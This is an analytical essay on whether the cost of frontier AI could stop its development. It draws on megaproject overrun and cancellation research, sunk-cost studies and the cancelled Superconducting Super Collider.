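# Can the cost of frontier AI stop it? What cancelled and completed megaprojects show

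## What it would mean for cost to stop frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. These systems write software, answer questions across many fields and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some people who fund and study this work expect it to lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

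Developing frontier AI has become one of the most expensive undertakings in the world. Governments and companies have abandoned others when costs grew, so it is reasonable to ask whether funding for frontier AI will run out before transformative AI arrives. The answer depends a good deal on what "run out" and "stop" mean.

### Why better systems have cost more

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network produces better outputs. Specialised chips do the arithmetic for each adjustment. The term "compute" refers to this computing work or to the stock of chips that does it.

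Developers buy more compute because it has reliably improved their models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that when developers use ten times as much compute in training, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, and it has held from small research models up to systems a million times larger. But it only describes past results, and it may fail at sizes nobody has tried. It also predicts technical scores, not what customers will pay. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

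Training is only part of the demand for compute. Newer models work through intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute each time somebody uses them. Bengio and colleagues note that research and development takes most of the compute budget at AI companies. But by their account, improvements in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year.

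So far that saving has not lowered the cost of training frontier models, because developers have kept attempting larger training runs. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that the cost grows about 3.4 times a year, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5.

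*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the best breakdown of development costs, but it is somewhat old and covers only four models, the latest from 2023. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the cost, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. Buildings take a larger share of spending when a company is expanding. Alphabet, Google's parent, put about 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment and 35 percent into data centres, according to company remarks reproduced in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Electricity is a small share of the cost, but a site is useless without a grid connection, and large transformers alone can take more than two years to arrive.

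Most of this is capital spending, meaning money spent on lasting assets such as buildings, power plants and chips rather than on running costs such as wages and electricity. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. The training run used up only about $40 million, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during the run, and the chips were then free for other work. Somebody had to raise the $800 million at the start, but the $40 million is the better guide to whether the model was worth training.

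*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI) plan capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the 2026 total for the first four companies is nearly three times what it was in 2024.

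### The argument from cancelled megaprojects

A megaproject costs about a billion dollars or more, takes years and involves many parties. The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, who has built a database of more than 23,000 projects, regards generative AI as a megaproject in its own right, on top of the countless giant data centres it requires. He said so in an interview with Jakobsen and Mortensen (2026), in *For lidt ”skin in the game” i offentlige megaprojekter*, and added that it might turn out to be a bubble. If he has classified it correctly, the history of tunnels, reactors and particle colliders is relevant evidence, and a pessimist can argue as follows:

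1. The bill for frontier AI is very large and still rising.
2. Projects of that size usually cost more than their sponsors planned.
3. When costs run far over, sponsors cancel.
4. Governments will not pay to keep this one alive.

Therefore the builders will abandon frontier AI before it becomes transformative.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 24 percent.

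**The bill.** A dollar total alone doesn't show whether AI costs too much to continue, since a sum that would ruin one company is a year's profit for another. Several years in which spending outgrew the income available to cover it would be better evidence. There are signs of this. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five big spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they put more into capital spending than their operations brought in. Revenue that kept pace with spending would be evidence against the premise, and AI can earn revenue while it is still being developed, unlike a collider or a tunnel, which earns nothing until it is finished. Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, although its commitments to buy compute are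 far larger than anything it has yet earned.

An older version of the worry rests almost entirely on this premise. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) quotes the researcher Lennart Heim, who warned that on the existing trend the hardware for one training run could cost more than the entire output of the United States by the mid-2030s. At 1 percent of national output, Heim said, "the capabilities need to be quite good." His argument doesn't require an overrun, since a project can match its estimate and still cost more than anyone will pay. Rejecting the megaproject argument therefore does not by itself refute Heim's.

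A cost overrun is the actual cost minus the estimate made when the project was approved, as a share of that estimate and in constant prices. Suppose a government approves a bridge at $2 billion and pays $3 billion. Before adjusting for inflation, the overrun is 50 percent. If prices in general rose 10 percent in the meantime, the $3 billion is worth about $2.73 billion in the original money, and the overrun is 36 percent. The choice of estimate matters just as much. The managers of two Danish sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, objected to the overruns researchers had published and wanted them measured from a later budget, drawn up after politicians had approved design changes. The researchers refused, and *Megaprojects and Risk* defends the estimate at the decision to build as the accepted standard.

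The record is bad by that standard. Flyvbjerg wrote in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that nine in ten megaprojects overrun, and that private projects overrun as well as public ones. Nine in ten is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, used as the starting point of a forecast. But it is unclear which past projects are comparable to frontier AI. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, compared 23 types of project and found that information technology carried a cost risk unlike any of the others, which is bad news if AI belongs in that category. But in the 2026 interview Flyvbjerg also says that builders do far better when they repeat one module many times, as with solar farms, than when they attempt one huge project such as a nuclear plant, and he names data centres among the things people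 should build by repetition.

It's also unclear what an overrun for frontier AI as a whole would be, because nobody approved a budget for it. Only individual sites have estimates. Data centres finished well above their approved budgets would therefore support the premise, and a run of sites finished near budget would undermine it. One early case seems to support it. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a developer announced an Oracle data centre campus in Michigan in 2025 at $7 billion and secured financing for it in 2026 at $16 billion. The developer did not explain the difference, and some of it may come from a larger design.

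**Cancellation.** The Michigan campus counts against the third premise, because lenders financed it at more than double the original price, after months of halting negotiation. If nearly all megaprojects overrun and sponsors finish most of them, an overrun alone is a poor sign of cancellation. A better test is to compare the abandonment rate among projects that overran badly with the rate among the rest. In an invented example, sponsors abandon 10 of 200 projects, or 5 percent, but 4 of the 20 whose costs doubled, or 20 percent. A gap like that would support the premise, even though most of those 20 projects were finished. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993, while the European laboratory CERN finished the Large Hadron Collider after its cost rose from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs, as Riordan, Hoddeson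 and Kolb recount.

Sponsors often carry on partly because of sunk cost, which is money already spent that nobody can recover whatever they decide next. Suppose a data centre has absorbed $6 billion, needs $4 billion more, and will be worth $5 billion when it opens. The owner should finish it, because spending $4 billion to get $5 billion is better than getting nothing, even though the project as a whole loses $5 billion. If the remaining bill were $7 billion, the owner should stop, regardless of the $6 billion already spent. AIP's *The Life of the LHC and the Death of the SSC* reports that Congress had already spent $2 billion on the Texas collider when it stopped the project.

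**State backing.** This is any government support that changes who bears a project's cost, including grants, loans, purchases and guarantees (promises to cover a borrower's payments if the borrower can't). The premise would gain support if a large AI builder ran short of money and its government let it fail. Signed loans or guarantees would undermine it, as would a history of states rescuing projects that private investors had given up. Flyvbjerg says in the interview that some megaprojects are so risky and unprofitable that only the public sector will undertake them, and that public decision-makers have less of their own money at stake. Both points suggest that a state might continue where a company would stop. But a state can also withdraw its support, as the US did when it cancelled the Texas collider, which had been a government project from the start.

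### Four outcomes that people confuse

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises are about individual projects and the conclusion is about a technology with many builders in several countries. "Cost stopped it" could also describe any of four different events.

| Outcome | An observation that would show it |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds further | For three years, no developer in any country trains a model with more compute than the previous record |
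| Building slows | Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter falls well below its present rate, while chips and powered sites stand unsold |
| The builder or owner changes | One company withdraws, and another company or a government finishes its sites or trains the next record model |
| Investors lose money while the technology carries on | Borrowers default and shares tied to AI lose much of their value, while the total compute in use keeps rising |

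Only the first of these counts as stopping completely. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, so sites already paid for would keep opening long after funding ended. The test therefore has to run for about three years. On the recent trend, the record would rise 125-fold in that time, so it would be easy to tell if it had stayed flat.

Even if computing power stopped growing, AI would still become more capable. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year, near the middle of the range that Bengio and colleagues give, then after three years the same chips would do the work of 27 times as many. Efficiency might not keep improving that fast without ever-larger experiments.

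A slowdown is easier to find than a stop, but also easier to misread. Epoch AI's figures show that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The earlier surge was exceptional, and 2.5-fold a year is still very fast. Slower growth also doesn't prove that money is the cause. Nearly six gigawatts of data centre capacity, a record, opened in 2025 amid the delays that Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes, and power was one of the constraints. Builders waiting for a transformer have money to spend. Unsold chips and unsold powered sites would suggest that builders lacked money, which is why the table requires both.

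When one builder stops and another carries on the work, it can look as if the work has ended to anyone who follows only one company or site. Physicists had hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle, in Texas, but it was found near Geneva. Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres, has halted sites in the United Kingdom and Norway and declined to expand its main one in Texas, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. Despite these cancellations, the industry as a whole was spending more than ever in the same year.

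Investor losses are the outcome people most often mistake for an end to frontier AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that on October 30, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worry about AI spending. Amazon and Alphabet had just told investors that they would spend more in 2027 than in 2026. A wave of defaults would be a much stronger example, since prices can recover after one bad day. Losses could still slow progress indirectly. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut them sharply, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms than on more chips. The likelihood of such cuts depends on how much of the construction relies on outside lenders and shareholders, and how much the companies can pay for from their own earnings.

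## How often large projects overrun and how often they are abandoned

The megaproject argument depends on the claims that very large projects usually overrun and that sponsors cancel the ones that overrun badly. Researchers have counted thousands of cases that bear on the first claim. The second is much harder to check, largely because of how they collected those cases.

### How to get a base rate

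To get a base rate, a forecaster takes a set of comparable past projects and divides the number that had the outcome in question by the number that started. The forecaster then adjusts the rate if there is good reason to think the new project is different. Flyvbjerg calls this reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) report in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* that the United Kingdom and Denmark have made it mandatory in public investment.

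The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team writing a textbook, and everyone on it expected to need about two years. Kahneman then asked the one member who knew how similar teams had fared. That colleague couldn't recall any that had taken less than seven years, and this team took eight. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner retell the story in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which Friedemann excerpts at length in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Kahneman's own account, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, adds that the same colleague guessed that about 40 percent of the teams had never finished. A forecaster who looked only at published textbooks would have missed those abandoned projects.

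### How often projects overrun, and by how much

The best-known figure, from *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, is that nine in ten megaprojects overrun. It is based on a 2002 study of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) explains that the share in the data was 86 percent, rounded up to nine in ten, and that the projects cost $349 million on average. The figure therefore comes mostly from projects too small to count as megaprojects, and only from transport.

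Overruns are much less common in the larger database that Flyvbjerg's group has built since. Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that just under half of more than 16,000 projects came in on budget. Flyvbjerg's colleague Alexander Budzier, interviewed for the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), puts the share at 50 percent for more than 22,000 projects. He says 8 percent were both on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits.

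The book also reports that 91.5 percent of projects miss their budget, their schedule or both. This does not confirm "nine in ten", because it includes the roughly 40 percent of all projects that kept to budget but were late. The larger database also includes many small projects and many more kinds of work, which probably explains much of the gap between 50 percent and 86 percent. A base rate for frontier AI therefore depends heavily on which of these samples is used.

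The size of an overrun depends heavily on the type of project. Flyvbjerg and Bester collected data on 2,062 public investments from 104 countries, begun or finished between 1927 and 2013, including cost data for 1,603.

| Type of project | Number with cost data | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% |
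| Bridges | 49 | 32% |
| Roads | 869 | 24% |
| All, including 6 bus lines | 1,603 | 39% |

The study's text gives the dam figure as 85 percent, but only 96 percent is consistent with the overall average of 39 percent. Roads make up more than half the sample and lower that average, so 39 percent is not a sensible default for an unfamiliar kind of project.

Even the average overrun for the right type of project can mislead, because a few extreme cases may produce most of it. The clearest evidence comes from information technology, where Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. The median project cost exactly what its sponsor expected, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, an average overrun of 80 percent, because a minority of projects had very large overruns.

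Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, overruns follow a power law, in which extreme values become rarer quite slowly. With the study's estimated exponent, the probability that such a project exceeds *x* times its estimate is about (*x*/2)^−1.3. About 41 percent of these projects would therefore exceed four times their estimate, and 12 percent would exceed ten times. The real data contain even more cases beyond ten times than the formula predicts. The proposed explanation is that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one causes faults in others. A computer simulation of such chain reactions produced overruns with the same pattern.

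*How Big Things Get Done* gives similar figures from the larger database, in which 18 percent of IT projects overrun by more than half, and those projects overrun by an average of 447 percent. This small group therefore adds about 80 percentage points to the average for all IT projects. Large overruns are more common among nuclear power plants, 55 percent of which overrun by half or more, and the average overrun for all plants is 120 percent. For the Olympic Games, 76 percent overrun by half or more, and the average overrun is 157 percent.

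These IT figures are not yet a reason for alarm about data centres, because most of the projects were small. The median IT project in the 2022 study had an estimated cost of $0.7 million. The largest overrun in the sample was on a small piece of office software that was budgeted at $1,500 and ended up costing $425,000. That ratio of about 280 is very little evidence about a campus that needs bank finance and its own substation.

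Flyvbjerg's group gathered nearly all of the data above, but other researchers have studied energy projects independently. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* (2014) describes one such database, covering about $820 billion of investment, in which more than 75 percent of projects overran and the average overrun was 66 percent. A newer study from Boston University found an average overrun of 40 percent and an average delay of almost two years. Nuclear plants again had the largest overruns, averaging 102.5 percent, or $1.56 billion each. The study included power plants as small as one megawatt, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). These studies rank the technologies in nearly the same order, despite their different averages.

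### Why estimates come out too low

Flyvbjerg and Bester found that planners, on average, underestimated the cost of all eight types of project, and that their estimates did not improve over 86 years. If planners were just making mistakes, they would have guessed too high about as often as too low.

One of the two causes Flyvbjerg gives is optimism. The chief executive of a large infrastructure company told Flyvbjerg and Bester that a high-speed rail line had overrun because construction was slow, the geology was difficult and prices rose. They agreed that all of this had happened, but replied that these problems occur on most such projects, so a planner who doesn't allow for them is being optimistic.

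The other cause is deliberate underestimation. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two co-authors wrote that the pattern was "best explained by strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying." The later book quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment." The book describes a mixture of the two causes, in which psychology matters most when little is at stake and politics becomes the main cause as the sums grow.

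The evidence for a bias is very strong, but the evidence for lying is weaker because honest optimism would produce the same pattern. So would a process in which nobody is biased. Suppose twenty towns each make an honest estimate for a tram line, and half happen to guess too low. The towns with low estimates are more likely to build, so a researcher who later studies finished tram lines will mostly find overruns. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that this kind of selection may affect their data and that statistics can't easily remove it.

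The reason for an overrun affects whether it leads to cancellation. A sponsor who was honestly optimistic is surprised by the overrun and may reconsider, while one who lied expected it and was counting on the project to survive it. Brown's advice was to start digging and make the hole so big that there would be no alternative to paying for it. Where sponsors think this way, large overruns and a high rate of completion go together, and an overrun is a poor predictor of cancellation.

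### Why repeated units overrun least

Solar power is at the other end of the book's table from nuclear plants, with an average overrun of 1 percent. Solar farms, wind farms, fossil-fuel power plants, transmission lines and roads are the only kinds of project in the table without a long tail of extreme overruns. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute this to builders assembling all five from many copies of a standard part. A crew installing factory-made solar panels, for example, is quick by the thousandth panel and knows what can go wrong.

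Builders of nuclear plants have almost none of these advantages. Each plant has many parts designed for its site. The builders can't run a trial version first, and few of them have built a plant before. A plant also earns nothing until all of it works, so every delay adds to the cost while no money comes in. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* reports that, for megaprojects in general, each extra year of construction is associated with an increase of 4.64 percentage points in the overrun. For London's Crossrail, a $26 billion railway, that would be about $1.2 billion a year.

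Repetition can help even within a single structure. The architects of the Empire State Building kept its floors as similar as they could, so the crews in effect built 102 one-storey buildings, one on top of another. The sponsors expected to pay $50 million and paid $41 million.

Flyvbjerg counts data centres among the things people should build from repeated units, and a hall full of identical racks does look more like a solar farm than a reactor. Data on actual sites can show whether builders have kept to their budgets. Repetition should also affect how projects are abandoned. A reactor's owner must finish it to get anything of value, whereas the owner of a half-built solar farm can stop there if money runs short and sell half the planned power. Cost pressure therefore seems more likely to shrink a project made of repeated units than to cancel it.

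### The dispute over where to start measuring

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction projects, attacked Flyvbjerg's findings in unusually strong language, including "fake news" and a comparison with Machiavelli. The reply, *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, is almost as harsh. The two sides also have a substantive disagreement about method.

The dispute is mainly about which estimate to measure overruns from. Flyvbjerg's group uses the budget at the time of the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say this inflates the overrun, and prefer the budget when the sponsor signs the construction contracts, which may be years later. If a government approves a railway at $1 billion, signs contracts for $1.3 billion and finally pays $1.4 billion, the overrun is 40 percent by Flyvbjerg's measure and about 8 percent by his critics' measure. The managers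 of the Danish sea crossings had earlier made much the same objection.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the right starting point for measuring an overrun depends on the question. They agree that the contract is the right starting point for judging a contractor. But they want to know whether the people who approved the project had sound information, and a budget drawn up after the approval can't show that. This seems right to me, though it also means that no single overrun figure suits every purpose.

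A parliament approving a budget needs the larger figure, and a bank lending after the contracts are signed needs the smaller one. A sponsor deciding whether to cancel needs neither, because only the remaining cost and the value of the finished project should count.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also object that the 258 projects in the 2002 study were not a representative sample. The group agrees and says it acknowledged this at the time. It argues that the true record is probably worse, because managers with embarrassing overruns have a reason to withhold their figures. That is plausible, but it is a guess about missing data. Notorious overruns might also attract auditors and so leave better records. Outsiders can't easily resolve the question, because many sources gave the group their figures under non-disclosure agreements.

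The critics have a weak case that overruns are uncommon. They cite a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most Australian transport projects finished close to their announced costs. But its researchers had no early cost data for 68 percent of the projects, and assumed that none of those had overrun at that stage. Among the 51 projects whose figures they had collected themselves, 65 percent overran, by an average of 52 percent. An earlier study by Love himself, which measured overruns from the contract, found them on 55 of 58 Australian projects. The dispute is a reason for caution about the size of overruns, but it gives little reason to doubt that they are frequent in transport.

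### What a sample of finished projects leaves out

The figures so far don't show how often sponsors abandon projects. Calculating an overrun requires a final cost, which an abandoned project never has. In a footnote to their 2022 IT study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that they left out terminated projects because organisations tend not to record final figures for them, and that including such projects would make the record look worse. Flyvbjerg and Bester also compare estimates with recorded final costs, so their sample leaves out abandoned projects too. The 120 percent average for nuclear plants presumably excludes the many reactors that US utilities ordered and then cancelled.

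These samples show that sponsors sometimes carry on through enormous overruns. The Sydney Opera House was completed and is in use, though it cost 1,400 percent more than estimated. During construction of Denmark's Great Belt rail tunnel, the sea flooded the works and ruined the boring machines. Engineers told Flyvbjerg that it would be cheaper to abandon the tunnel and start a new one. Politicians overruled them because an abandoned tunnel would be too embarrassing, and the tunnel ended up costing 120 percent more than estimated. But because the samples include only completed projects, they can't show what share of projects are completed.

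Anyone counting abandoned projects also has to decide whether to include projects that sponsors shrank, or finished and then scrapped. Japan's Monju reactor was finished in 1995, and a fire shut it down almost at once. The government closed it for good in 2016 after spending $12 billion. In 2019 California's governor cut back a planned high-speed railway between Los Angeles and San Francisco to a 171-mile inland section and left the rest to a future governor. Budzier describes a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system and got it running on time, only for a new chief executive to scrap it fifteen months later. A database of construction costs could record this as a success.

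### From an overrun to a chance of cancellation

*Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,870 of 4,677 finished IT projects cost more than estimated. Of those, 495 cost more than double the estimate, which is 10.6 percent of all finished projects. These counts cover only finished projects, so they can't by themselves show how likely a sponsor was, at the start, to abandon a project like these.

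For simplicity, we assume that sponsors abandon only projects heading for more than double their estimates. Let *q* be the share of such projects that they abandon. The 495 in the sample are the share that sponsors finished, 1 − *q*, so the number abandoned is 495 × *q*/(1 − *q*). Adding that to the 4,677 finished projects gives the number started.

| Assumed *q* | Abandoned projects missing from the sample | Abandoned share of all projects started |
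|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 124 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 495 | 9.6% |
| 80% | 1,980 | 29.7% |

Every row fits the published data equally well, so the overall chance of abandonment could be below 1 percent or close to 30 percent. Collecting data on another ten thousand finished projects would not narrow this range, because finished projects provide no information about *q*.

Multiplying *q* by the 10.6 percent gives too low an answer. The researchers counted only finished projects, so their figure falls as sponsors cancel more of the projects heading for a doubling. With *q* at 50 percent, half of those projects had dropped out before the count, and the multiplication gives 5.3 percent, a little over half the correct answer.

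To measure *q*, a researcher needs a list that includes every project at approval and follows each one until it is completed or abandoned. Two public records come closer to this than Flyvbjerg's samples do. One is the World Bank's database of private infrastructure projects in developing countries, which marks cancelled projects. But it counts a project as cancelled when the private company leaves, for example by handing its stake back to the government, which may then finish the work or keep the plant running. A cancellation rate from the database therefore includes some projects that only changed hands. It also doesn't separate projects that overran from those that failed for other reasons.

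US defence programmes are a better fit, because the law ties cancellation directly to cost. Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, the Pentagon must terminate a major weapons programme if its cost per unit rises at least 25 percent above the current baseline or 50 percent above the original one, unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it is essential and meets several other conditions. The share of programmes terminated after such a breach would directly estimate *q* for one kind of sponsor. That estimate would need careful interpretation, because a programme can breach the limit when the government decides to buy less. Cutting an order from 100 aircraft to 50, for example, spreads the development cost over fewer aircraft. An army that loses one vehicle programme also often starts another for the same purpose.

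A company building data centres is not subject to such a law and does not answer to voters, so even a good estimate of *q* for weapons would need adjusting before it could be applied to AI. That requires knowing why sponsors stopped some projects and kept funding others that had overrun just as badly.

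## Why public projects are cancelled or spared

A sponsor should ignore sunk costs and continue a project only if the finished project will be worth more than the remaining cost. Governments finish some projects that fail this test and abandon others for reasons that have little to do with it.

### The rule for continuing

For large projects, the rule must also account for the cost of stopping and any value in the unfinished work. Let *V* be the value of the finished project, *R* the remaining cost, *K* the cost of shutting down and *S* what the sponsor could get for the unfinished work. Finishing yields *V* − *R* and stopping yields *S* − *K*, so the sponsor should finish if *V* − *R* is larger.

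Shutdown costs alone can decide whether work continues. After Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, the Department of Energy ended all but two of 1,278 subcontracts. *Federal Research* (1994), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, explains the exceptions. One was a $3.1 million contract for collider parts. Finishing the parts would cost another $544,000 and ending the contract would cost about $632,000, so it was cheaper to finish them even if nobody ever used them.

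An overrun by itself is a poor guide to *R*. If a $1 billion bridge turns out to cost $2 billion, but the owner has already paid $1.7 billion, only $300 million remains and finishing is probably sensible. A project gets into trouble when its remaining cost grows faster than the sponsor pays it off. *V* is harder to estimate, at least for public projects. Unlike a data centre, a particle collider has no customers or resale price, so in practice legislators decide its value when they vote.

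### Attachment to past spending

Psychologists have found that people often let past spending sway their decisions. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, just as a rival brought out a better one. When the project was 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 students chose to spend the last $1 million. When the company had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 would put $1 million into the same idea. In a follow-up, students gave the plane a 41 percent chance of financial success if the company had already invested in it and 34 percent if it hadn't, so past spending may also distort people's forecasts.

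Those students had no money at stake, but the theatre-goers in another experiment did. Arkes and Blumer arranged discounts for randomly chosen buyers of season tickets. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season.

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) reviews 98 measurements of the effect and finds clear evidence for it. Training in economics did not reliably reduce it. The paper also describes studies that found no effect, including one in which players of a treasure-hunting game mostly ignored what they had paid to reach an island. Some researchers suspect that the experiments confuse attachment to past spending with a wish to finish something nearly done. The plane experiment can't separate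 the two, because the project was 90 percent complete as well as 90 percent paid for. If the effect comes from a wish to finish, it would protect only those large projects that are close to the end.

Politicians make the sunk-cost argument openly. Arkes and Blumer quote a senator who said in 1981 that ending a canal project after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars", and supporters of the Concorde airliner argued similarly. Arkes and Blumer attribute the effect to a desire not to appear wasteful. If so, a politician with that desire will want to cancel a project once the public regards the project itself as wasteful.

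Management researchers call persisting with a failing plan "escalation of commitment". In a 1976 experiment that both papers discuss, business students put more money into a failing option when they felt responsible for choosing it. New governments and newly elected legislators inherit the cost of projects they did not choose, so they should find it easier to stop them.

A low annual budget can also push a project towards cancellation, because inflation and running costs use up the money. Suppose a project has $6 billion of work left and prices rise 4 percent a year. Inflation adds $240 million to the remaining cost in the first year. If staff, security and upkeep cost another $300 million, a budget of $540 million leaves the remaining cost the same at the end of the year as at the start. A legislature that cuts the annual budget to save money can therefore raise *R* until the project is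 no longer worth finishing.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The collider was to be a 54-mile ring under the prairie south of Dallas, with about 10,000 superconducting magnets to steer two beams of protons into each other. President Reagan approved it in January 1987, partly because the United States was losing its lead in particle physics to Europe. In 1982, physicists had talked of a machine costing $2 billion to $3 billion, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994).

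| Date | Official estimate | House votes for and against the collider | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | $4.4 billion in 1988 prices, or $5.3 billion with expected inflation | | |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | 331–92 | 22% |
| 1991 | $8.25 billion | 251–165 | 40% |
| 1992 | $8.25 billion | 181–232 | 56% |
| June 24, 1993 | $8.25 billion, but over $11 billion according to GAO | 150–280 | 65% |
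| October 19, 1993 | Under revision, with GAO's figure still over $11 billion | 143–282 | 66% |

The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that an internal department estimate from autumn 1990 put the cost at $11.8 billion, a few months before the department published a figure of $8.25 billion. A departmental review in 1993 put the cost at $11.5 billion, according to the American Physical Society's history *October 1993*.

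The Congressional Budget Office had foreseen part of the increase. Webre (1988), in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, found an average overrun of 46 percent on the four accelerators the department had built in the 1980s, and raised the estimate from $4.4 billion to $6.4 billion in 1988 prices. That is roughly $7.7 billion with inflation, not far from the official 1991 figure. This base-rate forecast used only four cases, two of which had finished on or near budget. As is usual in such forecasts, the average also left out an abandoned project, the department's Isabelle accelerator in New York State.

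Little of the last increase, from $8.25 billion to more than $11 billion, came from construction. *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, attributes about $1.2 billion to items the department had left out, including much of the cost of the detectors, and at least $1.6 billion to the administration's plan to spend less each year and finish three years later. Officials expected construction and staffing to add perhaps $600 million beyond the $11 billion.

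The laboratory in Texas had estimated that with $650 million of federal money a year, the collider would take 18 months longer and cost $570 million more. At $550 million a year, it would never be finished, because overheads and inflation would eventually absorb most of the money. The president's budget projected $551 million for 1995 and only slightly more for the next two years. An Energy Department official told GAO that managers could rearrange the work to fit a smaller budget, but only up to a point.

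The department planned on $1.7 billion from other countries, chiefly Japan, but had received about $15 million by December 1992. According to Physics Today, neither Reagan nor his successor George Bush ever directly asked Japan's leaders to join as a partner. Riordan (2016), a historian of the project, found memos in the Clinton presidential library about a draft letter asking Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. White House advisers objected that the letter might suggest the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent it.

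The end of the Cold War had also weakened the case for the collider. For decades presidents and Congress had paid for accelerators partly to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. GAO's *Super Collider* (1993) found that this one would bring no direct benefit to national security.

The House first voted to cancel the collider in 1992, but negotiators from the two chambers restored the money. On September 30, 1993, the Senate voted 57–42 to set aside a motion to end the project, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296* (1993). Negotiators again agreed to fund the collider in full, but this time the House rejected their bill, as AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) reported the next day. The collider's supporters in the Senate then gave in. By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas between $279 million and $409 million, depending on what one counts. Contractors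 had dug nearly 15 miles of tunnel.

### Whether Congress was right to stop

In 1991 the federal government expected to pay $5.6 billion for the collider in all. By autumn 1993 it had paid $1.6 billion. The total was now $11 billion, of which the department expected $1 billion from Texas and only $400 million from abroad. That left the federal government with about $8 billion still to pay, more than the entire bill it had accepted two years earlier. A member of Congress who had thought the collider barely worth $5.6 billion in 1991 could vote to end it in 1993 without contradicting that judgment.

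Stopping also cost money. Officials first guessed that it might take $1.1 billion, including a settlement with Texas. By March 1994 the estimate was $568 million before any settlement, and Texas was claiming $539 million, which again made about $1.1 billion. Finishing would have cost the remaining $8 billion, about $7 billion more than stopping. Assuming the remains had little resale value, finishing made sense for the federal government only if the collider was worth about $7 billion more than it would cost to run. The department had put running costs at $270 million a year in 1988 prices.

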